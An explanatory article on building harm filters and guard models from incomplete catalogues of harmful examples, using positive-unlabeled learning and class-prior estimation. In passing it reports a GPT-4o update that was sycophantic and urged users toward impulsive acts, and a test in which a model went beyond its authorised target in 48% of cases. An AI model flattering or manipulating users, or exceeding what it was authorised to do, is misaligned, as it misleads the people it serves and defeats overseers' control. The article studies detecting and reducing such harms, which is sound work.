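# Learning to Avoid Harm from Incomplete Examples of Harm

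## Why collections of harmful examples are incomplete

AI developers use collections of harmful examples to teach software what to block, what to refuse and what to leave out of a training set. Such a collection, or *harm catalogue*, consists of the labelled harmful examples or the list of harm categories that a developer has when training begins. No catalogue contains every kind of harm. Two fields of machine learning study closely related problems. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from labelled examples of one class plus unlabelled data, and open-set recognition handles inputs from classes absent from training.

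OpenAI ran into the problem on 24 April 2025, when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company suspects that a combination of changes was responsible, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

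OpenAI tested the update before launch. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, plus some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The behavioural tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. But no deployment test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Research on emotional reliance was also under way, but it had not yet led to a test that a release had to pass. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said that this was the wrong decision.

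OpenAI added the missing tests later. For GPT-5, released that August, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model, against 0.145 for GPT-4o. In October the company added test sets for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, then ran the August model on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this model avoided disallowed content in 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental health cases. On the eleven older categories it scored between 65% and 93%. OpenAI built all of these sets from hard cases, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use, and a recent model will tend to score lower on a set made from recent failures than on an older set. Still, an updated model scored 97.6%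 and 92.6% on the two new sets, which suggests that OpenAI could fix the weakness once it set out to measure it.

Similarly, in 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI staff can use it internally.

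### Where developers use harm catalogues

One use for a catalogue of harmful examples is in a guard model, a separate classifier that reads prompts or responses and flags unsafe ones. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard model receives a list of harm categories and a user's request, sometimes with the response to it. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, for unsafe content, the category. The catalogue therefore supplies both the training examples and the list of categories.

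Refusal training changes the language model itself. Developers have traditionally trained a model either to help as fully as it can or to refuse outright, depending on whether their safety policy allows the request. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", which trains the model based on whether its response is safe rather than whether the request is allowed. The model can then answer a biology question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. Both methods need a policy that specifies which content is unsafe.

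Filters act earlier, removing harmful documents from the enormous body of text a language model learns from during pretraining. For GPT-5, OpenAI used its moderation service and other safety classifiers to help keep out material such as sexual content involving minors. What a filter misses is harder to notice than what a guard model misses. A user may complain when a guard model misses something, but nobody is likely to read a document that gets past a filter, because it sits among millions of others.

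### Why the catalogues stay incomplete

Collections of harmful examples are incomplete partly because there are so many kinds of harm. In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 safety policies from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories, then used language models to generate over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model whose training data has 14 reported harm categories and one more that is left out of the paper's breakdown. Some of the difference comes from dividing the same harms more finely, but much of it comes from harms such as insider trading and forged legal evidence, which are hard to fit into a short list written for chatbots. Even 400 categories are too few, because most of the policies came from Western institutions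 and global platforms, a gap that Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

They then tested 19 guard models on the collection. On categories from Instagram's policies, the average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much harm a detector finds with how often its flags are right) was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues attribute such gaps to risks that the models' developers under-represented. That is a reasonable guess, but a low score could also mean that a category is simply difficult. Four successive versions of Meta's LlamaGuard offer better evidence that coverage can grow, with the score for misinformation rising from 0.045 in the first version to 0.692 in the fourth. The score for hate speech, which the third version handled best, fell from 0.777 to 0.734 in the fourth, so broader coverage may make detection somewhat worse in familiar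 categories.

Lists of AI risks written for other purposes are also incomplete. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compared 74 published frameworks and sorted their contents into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered 8 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. Only 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting. Many of these risks are irrelevant to a guard model, which can't flag a decline in employment quality in a chat message, but the comparison shows how much careful authors leave out. The repository grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025). This growth doesn't measure new harms, because the maintainers added older frameworks as well as recent ones and the entries overlap.

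Some harms emerge only after a developer has finished a catalogue, so the developer had no examples of them to collect. Looking back on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI noted that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories of harm to emerge where existing ones overlap, for instance when language models control robots.

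What counts as harm also depends on who is deploying the system. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and "is not a claim about what constitutes harm in general". A bank and a games company may want to block different things, so each would find gaps in the other's list.

Generating examples by machine does not solve this problem. A developer can ask a language model for thousands of texts in each category, but somebody must first write down the categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model trained on such synthetic data, states that how finely the taxonomy divides each harm limits how completely the data can cover it. Given a broad instruction, the generator repeats a few typical cases. Adding subcategories makes the examples more varied, but only within the harms already listed.

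### Missed examples and missing categories

A catalogue can be incomplete in two ways. A *missed example* is a harmful item of a catalogued kind that nobody labelled. If a developer has labelled 500 phishing emails and overlooked 300 more, the 300 are missed examples. A *missing category* is a kind of harm with no labelled examples. If nobody has labelled any sycophantic replies, sycophancy is a missing category, even if many people at the company have discussed it.

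Safety data can miss examples of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents cases from HarmBench, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, that human annotators had marked safe although they broke the applicable policy. The requests were often disguised as professional work, such as a journalist writing an article. These cases are weak evidence of how common the error is, because they are a selection and the paper's own system made the corrections. The paper also reports the opposite error in another collection, BeaverTails, where annotators had marked harmless answers as unsafe because the topic was sensitive.

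A label can also mean something other than what its user assumes. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired responses for safety training, annotators chose the safer response in each pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to recheck the pairs, and the model classified 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe. One of them helped a user hide a license plate to take petrol without paying. A developer who read "chosen" as "acceptable" would misclassify all of these unsafe responses. The paper kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe, which left 6,962 of 43,452.

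Examples missed within a labelled category probably resemble the labelled ones, which helps a detector catch them. A missing category has no labelled examples, so whether a detector catches it depends on how much it shares with the harms in the catalogue, which is sometimes a lot. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment on a dataset with 14 risk categories, in which researchers removed four randomly chosen topics from a guard model's training data and then tested the model on them. The model still recognised most of those prompts as unsafe, and only copyright violations showed a notable drop, to 62.2%.

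Yu and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that existing guard models depend on predefined taxonomies and struggle with risks outside them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yu and colleagues also want a guard model to recognise that no listed category fits and to name the new one, which is harder than answering "unsafe". Still, good results on the four topics removed in the experiment are weak grounds for expecting a guard model to have caught the GPT-4o problem. Requests for help with one crime presumably look a lot like requests for help with another, but a request for copyrighted text looks more like an ordinary request for text, and a sycophantic reply may contain no forbidden subject.

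### Labels, assumptions and measures

In PU learning, a *labelled* item is one that somebody has marked as belonging to the class of interest. *Unlabelled data* are items that nobody has judged, a mixture of acceptable and harmful ones. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) illustrates this with medical records, which list diagnosed diseases and usually omit the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may have undiagnosed diabetes. Similarly, an unlabelled document may be acceptable or may be harmful in a way that nobody has marked.

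By convention, the labelled class is called "positive". Here, positive means harmful and negative means acceptable. Some papers treat acceptable data as the positive class instead, so a reader who compares results has to check which definition each paper uses.

The *class prior* is the share of the unlabelled data that belongs to the labelled class. If 2 in 100 unlabelled documents are harmful, the class prior is 0.02. Many PU methods require this number, but developers rarely know it.

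Most of those methods also need an assumption about how the labels came about. Write e(x) for the probability that a harmful item with features x received a label, and c for the share of all harmful items that did. The labels are *selected completely at random* (SCAR) if

e(x) = c for every harmful item x.

The labelled examples are a fair sample of all harm if every harmful item had the same chance of being labelled. Bekker and Davis show that, more generally, the frequency of any type of item among the labelled examples equals its frequency among all harmful items, multiplied by e(x)/c, where e(x) is the chance that a harmful item of that type is labelled and c is the average chance across all harmful items. When these chances differ, the labelled examples over-represent types that annotators find easily and under-represent those they tend to overlook.

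Missed examples are compatible with SCAR if annotators missed them at random, but a missing category is not, because e(x) is zero for every item in that category, while c is above zero if the catalogue contains any examples.

A detector's *recall* is the share of harmful items it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so neither figure means much alone. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the 19 guard models flagged on average just under half of the harmful social media content (a recall of 0.479).

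### An example with three kinds of harm

For example, a developer might have a corpus of 1,000,000 unlabelled documents, of which 980,000 are acceptable and 20,000 are harmful, so the class prior for harm is 2%. The harmful documents are of three kinds, A, B and C. The developer has a separate catalogue of labelled harmful examples, which contains A and B in a ratio of 5 to 3 but no C.

| Kind of harm | Documents in the corpus | Share of all harm | Share of the catalogue |
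|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 50% | 62.5% |
| B | 6,000 | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 4,000 | 20% | 0% |

The 16,000 documents of kinds A and B in the corpus are missed examples, and C is a missing category. Apart from C, the catalogue is as good as one could hope for. It has A and B in the same ratio as the corpus, and we can suppose that its examples of each kind are typical. A developer who looked only at the catalogue would see nothing wrong with it. The factor e(x)/c is 1.25 for both A and B, and 0 for C.

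Suppose that a detector flags every document of kinds A and B, no document of kind C, and 1% of the acceptable ones. Its recall is 100% on held-out examples from the catalogue but 80% on the corpus, where it flags 16,000 of the 20,000 harmful documents. It also flags 9,800 acceptable documents, so about 38% of the documents it flags are harmless. Of the 974,200 documents it leaves unflagged, roughly one in 244 is of kind C.

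## Training a classifier from labelled harm and unlabelled data

A developer who has a catalogue of harmful examples and a large unlabelled corpus can start training immediately by treating every unlabelled document as acceptable. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption about such data, but people often make it because it lets them use any standard classification method.

In the example with three kinds of harm, suppose the catalogue holds 1,600 examples, 1,000 of kind A and 600 of kind B. The corpus contains another 10,000 documents of kind A, and the shortcut marks all of them as acceptable. Only 1,000 of the 11,000 documents of kind A in the training data are then labelled harmful. A classifier that learns these proportions accurately gives each document of kind A a 9% probability of being harmful. Documents of kind B get the same probability, because 600 of 6,600 are labelled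 harmful. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the filter flags no documents.

Something close to this happens in experiments. Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with vehicles as the positive class. They used 1,000 labelled vehicles and 40,000 unlabelled images, about 16,000 of which also showed vehicles. When they treated the unlabelled images as negatives, 93% of the images the classifier flagged were vehicles, but its recall was 1.2%.

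### Correcting the scores

Lowering the cut-off is an obvious remedy. In the example, documents of kinds A and B score 9% and everything else scores zero, so a cut-off of 5% would catch all of A and B. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) worked out where the cut-off should be if the labels are selected completely at random (SCAR).

Write f(x) for the probability that a document with features x is harmful, and g(x) for the probability that it has a label. A classifier that treats unlabelled documents as acceptable learns g. Only harmful documents receive labels, and under SCAR each has the same chance c of receiving one, so

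g(x) = c × f(x), and therefore f(x) = g(x) / c.

A cut-off of 0.5 on f is the same as a cut-off of 0.5c on g. Dividing g by the constant c doesn't change the order of the scores, so a developer who only wants to rank documents for human review can skip the correction.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging g over labelled examples kept out of training. A document that is certainly harmful has f(x) = 1, so its g(x) should equal c. In the example, the average is 1/11, and dividing the scores of A and B by it raises them from 9% to 100%.

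Their second method trains the classifier again. Each unlabelled document now enters the data twice, once as harmful with weight w(x) and once as acceptable with weight 1 − w(x), where

w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

This weight is the probability that an unlabelled document is harmful. It is exactly 1 for A and B, so the missed examples count fully as harm.

Elkan and Noto tested both methods on protein records. They had 2,453 labelled records from a specialised database and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general one, and had checked by hand that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged with the labelled ones. A classifier trained on all the true labels reached an F1 score of 0.947. Rescaling the scores gave 0.931 and weighting gave 0.942. The best earlier method gave 0.928 and required hundreds of times as many training runs. This was a fairly easy case because 88% of the relevant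 records had labels, compared with about 7% in the example.

A lower cut-off helps only if the classifier also ranks documents well. Zhao and colleagues measured ranking with the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. On aerial images of buildings, some washed away by a tsunami, a classifier trained with unlabelled images as negatives had a recall of 12% but an AUC of 0.87, so a better cut-off would have found many of the positives it missed. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.59, only slightly better than guessing. A likely reason is that the network memorised which images had labels.

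Neither correction helps with kind C. No document of kind C has a label, so g(x) is zero, and dividing it by c still gives zero. The second method gives every document of kind C a weight of zero as harm and counts it as entirely acceptable.

### The unbiased PU risk

Many later methods build the correction into the quantity that training minimises. This quantity is the *risk*, the average over documents of a *loss* that measures how bad the classifier's output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If every document had a label, the risk would be

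R = πM + (1 − π)R_n,

where π is the class prior, M is the average loss for passing harmful documents and R_n is the average loss for flagging acceptable ones. The developer can calculate M from the catalogue, but R_n seems to require labelled acceptable documents.

The unlabelled data make up for their absence. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, set out the argument. A share π of the unlabelled documents is harmful and the rest are acceptable, so the average loss for flagging an unlabelled document is

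R_u = πR_p + (1 − π)R_n.

Here R_p is the average loss for flagging harmful documents. Flagging them is correct, of course, but one can still calculate the loss as if it were a mistake, using the catalogue. Rearranging gives

(1 − π)R_n = R_u − πR_p,

and putting this into the first equation gives

R = πM + R_u − πR_p.

Every term now comes from labelled harm or unlabelled data. If SCAR holds and the developer knows π, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it averages out to the true risk over many samples.

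Suppose the catalogue did cover all three kinds of harm, and a filter flags all harmful documents and 1% of the acceptable ones. R_p is then 1, and R_u is 0.0298 because the filter flags 2.98% of the corpus. The developer can measure the false alarms without labelling any acceptable documents by calculating R_u − πR_p = 0.0298 − 0.02 = 0.0098, which is 1% of the 98% of documents that are acceptable.

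Unlabelled data can even be more useful than labelled acceptable documents. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that PU learning has a tighter limit on its error than ordinary supervised learning when

π/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n_n,

where n_p, n_u and n_n are the numbers of labelled harmful, unlabelled and labelled acceptable documents. With 1,600 fair examples of harm, a million unlabelled documents and a prior of 2%, this holds until the developer has about 427,000 labelled acceptable documents. The result compares upper limits on error, which may be far from the actual errors, and it requires a model that isn't too flexible.

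### Why neural networks drive the risk below zero

The true loss for flagging acceptable documents can't be negative, but its estimate, R_u − πR_p, can be, because it is the difference between averages from two samples. A neural network with enough parameters can memorise the 1,600 catalogue examples, flag exactly those and pass the whole corpus. Then M is 0, R_u is 0 and R_p is 1, which gives an estimated risk of −0.02. A perfect filter would score 0, so minimising the estimate favours the network that has memorised the catalogue, even though it passes all 20,000 harmful documents. If the loss function has no upper limit, the estimate can keep falling indefinitely.

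Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The risk on the training data fell below zero, while the risk on new digits went up.

Their repair is to stop the estimate for acceptable documents from going below zero:

R = πM + max(0, R_u − πR_p).

The algorithm trains on small batches of data. When R_u − πR_p is negative on a batch, it takes a step that raises this difference, which undoes some of the memorising. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. In tests on four datasets with 1,000 labelled positives each, the change stopped the overfitting. On three of the datasets, the resulting classifiers beat those from ordinary supervised training with a limited set of negatives, and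 on the fourth they performed about as well.

Kiryo and colleagues also tested the method with wrong values of π, from 20% too low to 20% too high. Values that were too low hurt performance more than values that were too high, and on CIFAR-10 the value 20% too high gave the best result. They suggest that a larger π moves the method further from the version that overfits. These results are encouraging for a developer who can only guess at π, but the positive class made up 40% to 50% of every dataset, far more than the 2% of harm in the example. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative risk to cases where one class is much rarer and the positives hidden in the unlabelled data are hard to tell from negatives.

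### What the risk does with kind C

With the real catalogue, which contains only A and B, the calculation comes out differently. Write pass(C) for the average loss for passing documents of kind C and flag(C) for the average loss for flagging them, and likewise for the other kinds. Over the whole corpus,

R_u = 0.016 × flag(A, B) + 0.004 × flag(C) + 0.98 × flag(acceptable).

The developer has to choose a value for π. An estimate based on the catalogue would probably come out near 0.016, because that is the share of the corpus that resembles the labelled examples. With this value, πR_p cancels the first term of R_u exactly, and the estimated risk becomes

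0.016 × pass(A, B) + 0.004 × flag(C) + 0.98 × flag(acceptable).

The estimate replaces the term 0.004 × pass(C) in the true risk with 0.004 × flag(C), so training counts each flagged document of kind C as a false alarm and teaches the filter to pass it.

Suppose that somebody tells the developer the true prior, 0.02. The estimated risk is now

0.02 × pass(A, B) − 0.004 × flag(A, B) + 0.004 × flag(C) + 0.98 × flag(acceptable).

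Training now rewards the filter more for catching A and B, but the term for C hasn't changed. No value of π can change it, because π multiplies only averages over the catalogue, which contains no C.

The non-negative version behaves a little differently with the true prior. If the loss counts mistakes, a filter that already flags all of A and B can flag another 4,000 documents before R_u − πR_p rises above zero, so those extra flags don't raise the estimated risk. Flagging the corpus's 4,000 documents of kind C therefore gives the same estimated risk as flagging any 4,000 acceptable documents. The developer can use the correct prior to work out how much harm is missing from the catalogue, but not which documents it consists of.

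The calculation so far assumes that the classifier can tell C apart from everything else. Whether it can depends on its *representation*, the numbers into which a network converts each document. If a group of documents have nearly the same representation, the classifier must flag all of them or none. With π at 0.016, flagging is the better choice if the group contains more documents of kinds A and B than of all other kinds together. With π at 0.02 and the unbiased risk, each document of kind A or B counts one and a half times. If C forms its own group, the classifier passes it under either value. If the 4,000 documents of kind C are grouped with the 10,000 of kind A, the classifier flags all 14,000, but if the C documents are scattered among ordinary text, it passes them. C is caught only if the representation places it near A and B. This could explain why the guard model mentioned earlier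 still recognised most prompts on four topics that researchers had removed from its training data.

In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They analyse a learner that considers every rule that flags all the labelled examples and picks the one that flags the fewest unlabelled documents. A rule for A and B flags 16,000 documents in the corpus and a rule for all three kinds flags 20,000, so this learner picks the rule for A and B and also fails to flag C.

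Their results show how many labelled examples such a learner needs if one of the available rules is perfect. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows in proportion to d/(rε), where d measures the flexibility of the rules and ε is the error the developer will tolerate. The third quantity, r, compares two shares for any set of documents on which two available rules disagree. It is the smallest value of the set's share of the labelled examples divided by its share of all harm. Mansouri and Ben-David also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other learner can do much better in the worst case.

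If one available rule flags all three kinds and another flags only A and B, they disagree about C, which has no labelled examples. Then r is zero, and the bound gives no guarantee, however many labels there are. But if every available rule treats B and C alike, the smallest ratio is 37.5% of the catalogue to 50% of all harm, or 0.75, and the developer needs only about a third more examples than with fair labels. So a less flexible classifier may be better at catching a missing category, though it will also wrongly flag more text if the shared features are crude.

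Mansouri and Ben-David show how large a learner's error can be when the developer doesn't know π. If no available rule is perfect, the error can be (1 − π)/π times that of the best rule, even with fair labels. For a prior of 2%, that is 49 times. Even a rough estimate of π helps greatly. If the developer puts π at 0.016 when it is 0.02, another of their bounds limits the error to about 1.7 times that of the best rule, plus a sampling error. That bound also assumes SCAR, so it doesn't apply to the catalogue without C.

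### How close PU learning comes to full supervision

PU methods have usually done worse than training with complete labels, even when the labelled examples are a fair sample. Zhao and colleagues used animals as the positive class in CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs. The non-negative method classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 75.4% for the best existing method that needed no labelled negatives and 89.7% for full supervision.

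Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor representations. Their method, NcPU, pulls together the representations of images with the same provisional label and limits the influence of dissimilar pairs, which may be mislabelled. It scored 88.3% on CIFAR-100. Adding their representation loss to the unbiased PU risk raised accuracy from 61.7% to 83.7%, which is good evidence that representation matters. However, the same loss also improved full supervision, to 94.6%, so the gap between NcPU and full supervision when both use it is about six points rather than one.

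These tests drew the labelled images from the whole positive class, so no category was missing from the labels. If a category were missing, better representations could make the results worse. If C starts with the provisional label "acceptable", NcPU will tend to pull it towards acceptable documents and away from A and B.

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that needs no training on each new dataset because it was pretrained on synthetic PU problems. The network takes the labelled and unlabelled items together as one input and classifies all the unlabelled ones in a single pass. On 20 benchmark problems, it had better average accuracy and AUC than four standard PU methods. But Liu and colleagues generated the synthetic problems under SCAR, so pretraining did not prepare the network for a kind of harm that has no labelled examples.

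### Comparing filters without labelled acceptable data

A developer must also choose a method and its settings, and much of the published evidence is a poor guide. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* and found that many earlier papers had tuned theirs on validation data with labelled negatives, which a PU learner isn't supposed to have. On one version of CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a method called Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% to 50.2%, no better than chance, when they chose its settings using only positive and unlabelled data instead of the true labels. The non-negative method's accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.0%.

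The unbiased and non-negative risks assume that the labelled examples were collected separately from the unlabelled data. Many experiments instead take the labelled items out of the unlabelled pool, which lowers the share of positives left in it. If half of a pool is positive and half of the positives are labelled and removed, a third of the remaining items are positive. Wang and colleagues correct for this by putting the labelled items back when they calculate the loss on unlabelled data. This raised the accuracy of the unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% on the same version of CIFAR-10. After such corrections, no method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple methods did well.

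Wang and colleagues recommend choosing settings with two measures that need no labelled negatives. Proxy accuracy is 2π times the classifier's recall on labelled examples, plus the share of unlabelled items that it classifies as harmless. Under SCAR, proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π, so both rank classifiers in the same order. Proxy AUC is the ordinary AUC computed with the unlabelled items treated as negatives. Bekker and Davis describe an older criterion, the squared recall divided by the share of all items that the classifier flags.

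All three fail when a category is missing. The table compares two filters for the example corpus. Neither flags any acceptable documents, but one flags only A and B, while the other flags all the harmful documents.

| Measure | Flags A and B | Flags A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 80% | 100% |
| True accuracy | 99.6% | 100% |
| Recall on held-out catalogue examples | 100% | 100% |
| Proxy accuracy, with π = 0.02 | 1.024 | 1.020 |
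| Proxy AUC | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Squared recall divided by share flagged | 62.5 | 50 |

Recall on the catalogue can't distinguish the two filters, and the worse one scores better on the other three measures a developer could calculate. To find out that the second filter is better, someone has to read some of the documents that the filters classify differently.

### Unlabelled data in content moderation

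Moderation datasets usually include labelled acceptable examples too. This allows *semi-supervised* learning, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples of both classes and many unlabelled ones. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea tried this in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025), using WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and responses in 13 risk subcategories. They kept the labels of 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and hid the labels of the other 75,000.

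In the methods Dinută and colleagues tested, the classifier first predicts a label for each unlabelled prompt. If it is confident enough, the prediction becomes a provisional label, and training pushes the classifier to give the same answer for a reworded version of the prompt. The researchers had two uncensored language models do the rewording, with instructions to replace harmful phrases but keep the harmful intent.

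The best of these classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.856. Training on the 2,000 labelled prompts alone gave 0.828, and training on all 77,000 labels gave 0.870. With only 200 labels, adding the unlabelled prompts raised the score from 0.748 to 0.795. A developer with a small, representative sample of labelled harm can therefore get most of the benefit of a much larger one by adding unlabelled prompts.

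Dinută and colleagues chose the labelled prompts at random, so the 1,000 harmful ones probably included some from every subcategory. The experiment therefore tested the effect of missing examples rather than a missing category. A missing category could fare worse under this kind of training, because a classifier that is confident the category is acceptable will provisionally label its examples as acceptable and then learn from those labels.

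Adding unlabelled data may make a classifier worse on prompts from outside the collection it was trained on. On OAIMod, a separate moderation dataset, Dinută and colleagues' classifier trained on 2,000 labels alone scored 0.659. Every version that also used unlabelled prompts did worse, including the one that had done best on WildGuardMix, which scored 0.585. They suggest that their model may have been too small and their unlabelled data too uniform, since all of it came from the same collection as the labels.

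## Estimating how much harm the labels miss

The PU risk depends on the class prior, which is the share of the corpus that is harmful. Some methods for labelled examples that cover only part of a class depend on it too. A developer can't work out the prior by counting labels, because a small catalogue may mean either that the corpus contains little harm or that annotators have found little of it.

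Bekker and Davis show how these two possibilities trade off. If c is the share of all harmful items that have labels, and the developer collected the catalogue separately from the corpus, then

π = ((1 − c) / c) × (labelled examples / unlabelled documents).

The example has 1,600 labelled examples and a million unlabelled documents. If annotators found half of all the harm, π is 0.16%. If they found one in every 101 harmful items, π is 16%.

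Elkan and Noto's method seems to avoid this problem, but only by assuming that any document resembling labelled harm is certainly harmful. It estimates c from the scores of held-out labelled examples, which gave 1/11 in the example and therefore a prior of 1.6%.

### Why the data allow more than one answer

Suppose 16,000 documents in a corpus look just like the labelled examples. All of them might be harmful, or 10,000 might be harmful and the other 6,000 might be acceptable documents with the same wording, such as questions from worried parents about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The catalogue of labelled examples and the corpus would look the same in both cases, so collecting more of either doesn't help tell the cases apart.

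Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, set out the general problem. For any group of documents S, let H(S) be the share of labelled harm that falls in the group, F(S) the share of the corpus, and G(S) the share of everything else in the corpus. Then

F(S) = πH(S) + (1 − π)G(S).

The developer can measure F and H but has no sample of G. If one value of π fits the data, every smaller value fits too, because the developer can count some of the harmful-looking documents as part of G. But π can't exceed the smallest value of F(S)/H(S) over all groups S that contain labelled harm. For example, if a group holds 10% of the labelled harm and 0.2% of the corpus, π can't be more than 2%, because a higher π would require more documents in the group than it has.

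Blanchard and colleagues reverse the roles, using labelled normal items to estimate the share of novelties. Applied to labelled harm, their results give the developer an upper limit on π that holds at a chosen confidence level, whatever the documents are like. They also prove that, apart from some simple cases, no useful lower limit of this kind exists, because the rest of the corpus may contain text that is arbitrarily hard to tell from labelled harm.

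### Irreducibility and anchor sets

A single answer requires an assumption about the unlabelled documents. The usual assumption, *irreducibility*, is that G is not itself a mixture containing H, so no part of the remaining corpus, however small, has the same distribution as the labelled harm. Under this assumption, the maximum is the true prior.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, give a condition that is equivalent to irreducibility and easier to picture: some documents are harmful with a probability of 1, or as close to 1 as one likes. The two classes can still overlap everywhere, as in an example from *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) of two bell curves with different centres, where the labelled class is at least as spread out as the other. Far enough out on one side, almost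 everything belongs to the labelled class.

If irreducibility fails, the maximum is too high. Write β for the largest share of G that could have the same distribution as labelled harm. The maximum is then

π + (1 − π)β.

When harm is rare, a small β makes a large difference. If the true prior is 50% and β is 1%, the maximum is 50.5%, which hardly matters. If the true prior is 1.6%, the same β gives a maximum of 2.58%, so more than a third of the apparent harm is acceptable text.

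Whether irreducibility holds for safety data probably varies by subject. Explicit threats of violence seem likely to include some text that is harmful beyond doubt. Questions about chemistry or computer security may not, because people with different purposes can use the same words. If the labelled examples are a fair sample of all harm, a developer needs only one group of text that is harmful beyond doubt, because the maximum depends only on the group with the smallest ratio. But irreducibility is difficult to check without a sample of G, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*.

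Irreducibility also doesn't determine how much data an estimate needs. The purest groups may be extremely small, in which case an estimator approaches the true prior arbitrarily slowly. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for any estimator and any fixed sample sizes, the average error on some problem exceeds a constant that doesn't shrink as the samples grow.

A stronger assumption, that an *anchor set* exists, rules out such cases. An anchor set is a group that contains some of the labelled class and nothing from the rest of the corpus, so H(S) is above zero and G(S) is zero. It might consist of documents with a phrase that only one kind of scam uses. In *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, Scott (2015) proved that the error shrinks at a known rate under an assumption of this kind. Yao and colleagues give the rate as √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller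 sample. With 1,600 labelled examples, and ignoring the constant factor, this is about 7 percentage points. Real errors may be much smaller than this worst-case figure, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a prior of 1.6%.

### Estimating the prior when irreducibility fails

Yao and colleagues propose *regrouping*, which changes the problem slightly so that the irreducibility assumption holds. They choose a small group of documents mostly from the labelled class and count every document in it as part of that class. The estimate is then too high only by the share of the corpus they have wrongly counted. They prove that regrouping with a well-chosen group gives a smaller error than not regrouping when the classes overlap, and that it doesn't make the estimate worse if irreducibility already held.

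In practice they train a classifier to tell the labelled examples from the unlabelled ones, copy the 10% of unlabelled items that look most like labelled ones into the labelled sample, and run an existing estimator on the result. On nine real datasets, this lowered the average error of all five estimators they tried. The lowest average error was 10.0 percentage points, down from 11.6 for the same estimator without the copied items.

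The 10% rule doesn't suit rare harm. In the example corpus, following it would mean copying 100,000 documents into a catalogue of 1,600, although the corpus contains only 16,000 documents of kinds A and B. The smallest ratio would rise from 1.6% to about 9%. A developer could avoid much of this by using a smaller sample of the corpus or copying a smaller share, but would have no obvious way to choose the right amount.

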